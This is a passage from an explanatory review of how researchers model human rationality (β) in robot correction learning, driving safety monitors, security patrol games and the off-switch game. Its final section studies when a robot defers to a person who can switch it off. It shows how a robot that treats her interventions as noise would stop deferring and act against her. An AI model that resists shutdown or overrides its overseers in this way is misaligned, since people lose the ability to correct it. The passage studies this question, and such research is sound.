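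where k is the number of dimensions of the push and c is the assumed cost of effort. Suppose a push of size 6 would have been enough to bring the cup closer to the table. A push of 6.5 gives a β about ten times as high as a push of 10, because most of the extra force in the larger push did something that the known features do not explain. Bobu and colleagues used recorded pushes to learn which values of β are typical of corrections that the robot's features can explain. The program learns less from a correction the less likely it is to be one of these.

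A study with 12 new participants compared this method with one that takes every correction at face value. When people corrected something outside the robot's list, regret was significantly lower with the estimated β. When they corrected something on the list, the methods did not differ significantly. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes in the robot's behaviour with the estimated β, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. A low β can stop the robot from drawing the wrong conclusion from a correction, but the robot can't use it to work out what the person wanted.

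How the robot should respond depends on the setting. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it might stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring the correction is reasonable if the person bumped into the arm by accident, but not if she was trying to protect something the designers forgot to account for.

### Drivers who lead and drivers who follow

The walkers in Fisac and colleagues' model ignore the robot, but drivers respond to one another. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) allows for two roles. A follower responds as best she can to what the robot car is doing, while a leader chooses what is best for her assuming the robot car will respond. In both roles, she chooses among whole trajectories by the logit rule.

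Their program is a safety monitor, which overrides the car's usual controls when a collision is close to becoming unavoidable. It works in six steps:

1. It keeps a joint probability for each combination of role and β, where β can be 0.1, 1 or 20.
2. It observes a short stretch of driving and updates the six probabilities according to how well each combination predicted it.
3. It predicts the other driver's next trajectories by averaging over the six combinations.
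4. It discards every trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less.
5. It finds the most extreme acceleration and steering in the remaining trajectories, and assumes that the driver might do anything within those limits.
6. It works out from which positions the robot car could no longer avoid a collision if the driver did the worst thing within the limits. When the cars reach the edge of this region, the monitor takes over.

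If β is low under both roles, all the trajectories are about equally likely, and the fourth step discards hardly any of them. The monitor then guards against anything the other car can physically do, as a traditional worst-case monitor always does.

The fourth step shows why overestimating β is dangerous here. In the merging example, a threshold of 0.001 would exclude the one action that matters, the driver failing to yield, once β exceeded about 3.5. The monitor would then no longer protect against it.

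β is harder to identify when a driver's role is unknown, because a driver who keeps her speed may be a reliable leader or a careless follower. Suppose braking is better by 2 for a follower, keeping speed is better by 2 for a leader, and β is either 0.1 or 3. Suppose also that all four combinations of role and β are equally likely at first.

| What the driver does | Probability that she is a leader | Probability that β = 3 |
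|---|---|---|
| keeps her speed once | 77% | 50% |
| keeps her speed twice | 86% | 66% |
| keeps her speed, then brakes | 50% | 1% |

A driver's first action is evidence about her role but not about β. We learn about β only from whether her later actions are consistent with the first, and this works only if her role stays the same. If she insists at first and then gives way, she may have been negotiating sensibly, but a model that holds her role fixed will infer a β close to zero. Roles, like levels of reasoning, are also hard to tell apart when β is low.

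Tian and colleagues simulated three kinds of drivers. Some played the assumed game well, some played it noisily, and some drove on without reacting to anything. The table shows how often the monitor overrode the robot car's controls.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst case | Roundabout, role and β | Highway, worst case | Highway, role and β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the game well | 23.3% | 4.7% | 28.3% | 9.2% |
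| plays the game noisily | 29.8% | 7.3% | 43.2% | 17.4% |
| does not react | 42.1% | 41.7% | 64.8% | 62.3% |

The new monitor intervened much less often than the worst-case monitor when the driver followed the model, and almost as often when she did not. Neither monitor allowed a collision. But each row represents only 20 interactions in each scenario, and even 120 interactions without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 2.5 per cent, which would be far too high on a real road.

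Tian and colleagues also tested the monitor with each of the two unknowns removed. Without β, the monitor relied completely on its model of the roles, and the robot car collided with the unreactive driver in 25 per cent of interactions. Without the roles, the monitor modelled drivers as ignoring the robot car, so drivers who made room for it appeared to have a low β. The monitor then intervened 24.7 per cent of the time, about as often as the worst-case version. A wrong assumption about how people respond to one another can therefore make cooperative people look irrational.

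Finally, they replayed 200 interactions between real cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The new monitor classified fewer of these interactions as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did, though it still flagged some routine human driving. This suggests that it would interfere less in real traffic. The replay doesn't show that the monitor would prevent accidents, because the recorded drivers could not respond to its interventions.

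### Patrols against imperfect attackers

In a security game, a defender divides a limited number of guards among several targets. An attacker observes how often each target has a guard and then chooses where to attack. The classical solution assumes that the attacker never makes a mistake and breaks ties between equally good targets in the defender's favour.

A small example shows how much can depend on these assumptions. A defender has one guard, who can protect either target A or target B. If the attacker strikes A when it is unguarded, the attacker gains 4 and the defender loses 4. If the attacker strikes B when it is unguarded, the attacker gains only 1 but the defender loses 20. If the attacker strikes a guarded target, neither side gains or loses anything.

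Against a perfect attacker, the classical solution is to guard A 80 per cent of the time. Both targets are then worth 0.8 to him on average. If he breaks the tie by attacking A, the defender's expected loss is 0.8. But an attacker who follows the logit rule attacks tied targets equally often at every β. The defender's expected loss from an attack on B is 16, so the overall expected loss rises to 8.4. The table compares this plan with three others.

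| Plan | Share of time guarding A | Loss if β = 1 | Loss if β = 3 | Loss if the attacker never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best against a perfect attacker | 80% | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| best against β = 3 | 56% | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| best against β = 1 | 34% | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| robust plan (MATCH) | 28% | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The defender loses 0.9 by planning for β = 3 when the true value is 1, and 0.6 by making the opposite error. Planning for a perfect attacker is much worse, because the attacker's mistakes can hurt the defender more than his best choice does. Mistakes can't do this in a zero-sum game, where the defender's loss always equals the attacker's gain. In such a game, the best plan against a perfect attacker limits the defender's expected loss whatever the attacker does.

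*Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games*, by Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, presented algorithms for planning against attackers who follow the logit rule, and tested the plans on human subjects. The plans did better than the previous leading methods, and β = 0.76 per point became the standard estimate for the logit attacker. But real attackers provide little data, so a security agency may have no good way to estimate their β.

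Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that doesn't need a β. It limits how much an attacker's mistake can cost the defender:

extra loss to the defender ≤ factor × loss to the attacker from his own mistake.

The defender chooses the factor. In the example, with a factor of 1, the defender guards A 28 per cent of the time. If the attacker then chooses B instead of A, he loses 2.6 and the defender loses an extra 2.6. As the last row of the table shows, the robust plan is never the best one, but its loss hardly depends on β.

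In Pita and colleagues' experiment, 363 people played 8,823 games online. In each game, the player saw the payoffs for eight gates and the probability that one of three guards would be at each gate, and then chose a gate to attack. MATCH did as well as or better than the plan that assumed logit attackers in more than 90 per cent of 104 settings. The researchers kept MATCH's factor at 1 without tuning it, and MATCH still did better when they re-estimated the logit model's β from more data.

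This looks like a strong argument against using a fitted β. But Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, found that the weakness lay mainly in the assumed payoffs. The earlier model assumed that attackers respond to expected value. Nguyen and colleagues replaced expected value with a weighted sum:

−9.85 × probability of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty,

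where the penalty is a negative number. They set β to 1, which is a harmless convention here. According to these weights, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of a guard deters attackers as much as a loss of 2.7 points of reward. Under expected value, the same rise would matter more at targets where the reward and penalty are larger.

Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from only 33 people who played ten games each. They compared the resulting predictions with attackers' choices in 100 other settings. The predicted frequencies were statistically compatible with the observed ones in 51 per cent of the settings, against 8 per cent for the logit model based on expected value. In a new experiment with 22 settings, plans based on the weighted sum did significantly better than MATCH in 13 and significantly worse in one.

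The robust method, MATCH, also improved when it used the same information. After Nguyen and colleagues gave it the weighted sum and a tuned factor, the fitted plans won in five settings and lost in three, with no significant difference in the other 14. They had chosen these settings because the methods recommended different patrols there, so typical differences are probably smaller. Experts from Israeli military intelligence chose more rationally than the online participants. Against these experts, the fitted plans clearly beat plans built for a perfect attacker but had a more limited advantage over MATCH.

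Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, return to the problem of ties in a simulation of computer security. The defender places decoys in a network of 16 machines, several of which are copies of one another. The classical plan makes five machines equally attractive to the attacker. Its predicted payoff for the defender is −76.92, but its actual payoff against logit attackers is about −77.4. Rahman and colleagues made one plan for each of six values of β between 0.5 and 50, and tested each plan against attackers at each of the six values. Every plan beat the classical one, even when the assumed β was a hundred times too high or too low.

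The advantage was at most 0.49 points, which is less than 1 per cent. It reached about 17 points under an older system for scoring the severity of security flaws, because the tied machines then differed much more in their value to the defender. The gains of 46 to 175 per cent in the abstract come from separate runs with rescaled payoffs, and a percentage gain in utility depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. The differences within the grid of assumed and true values also need caution, because several of the published figures imply that a plan did better against an attacker than the plan made for his true β, which is impossible by definition.

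Rahman and colleagues also tested the plan for β = 2 against 18 simulated attackers, most of which did not follow the logit rule. It did better than the classical plan against 12 of them, about as well against two and slightly worse against four. Those four concentrated on a single best target, which is the behaviour the classical plan is designed for. In this game, expecting some mistakes helps the defender more than knowing exactly how frequent they are.

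### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced the off-switch game in 2017 to study when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is unsure whether an action would be good for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to her by proposing the action and letting her allow it or press the switch. If she knows what is good for her and never makes a mistake, deferring is always at least as good as the other two choices.

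If she does make mistakes, the value of deferring depends on β. Suppose the action is worth 2 to her with 70 per cent probability and −2 with 30 per cent probability. Acting at once is worth 0.8 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. Let q be the probability that she makes the right decision, which is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2β)) under the logit rule. The value of deferring is then

0.7 × 2 × q − 0.3 × 2 × (1 − q) = 2q − 0.6.

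This exceeds 0.8 when q is above 70 per cent, so the robot should defer if she is more likely to be right than it is, which happens when β is above 0.42. If the robot were 95 per cent sure that the action was good, it should defer only if she would be right more than 95 per cent of the time, which requires a β above 1.47.

In this game, underestimating β is worse than overestimating it. If the robot assumes β = 0.2 when the true value is 3, it acts without asking and loses 0.6 on average. If it assumes 3 when the true value is 0.2, it defers to an unreliable person and loses 0.2. Choosing a low β to be safe, as in the merging example, would make this robot more likely to override people.

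The logit rule also implies that she will notice large dangers. Even at β = 0.2, she would allow an action worth −20 only 2 per cent of the time. A robot that relied on this would defer to her especially about the most dangerous actions, which is sensible only if she can see the danger.

It matters even more whether we read a low β as a fact about the person or about the model. Suppose the robot's list of possible goals omits something she cares about, and she keeps switching it off for that reason. Her choices look random to the robot, so its estimate of β falls. If it takes this as evidence that she is unreliable and stays 70 per cent sure that its action is good, it will stop deferring once the estimate drops below 0.42, even though her interventions are its only evidence of the missing goal. If it takes the low β as evidence that its model is wrong, it should become less sure that the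 action is good. Once it is only 50 per cent sure, deferring is the best choice at any β above zero.
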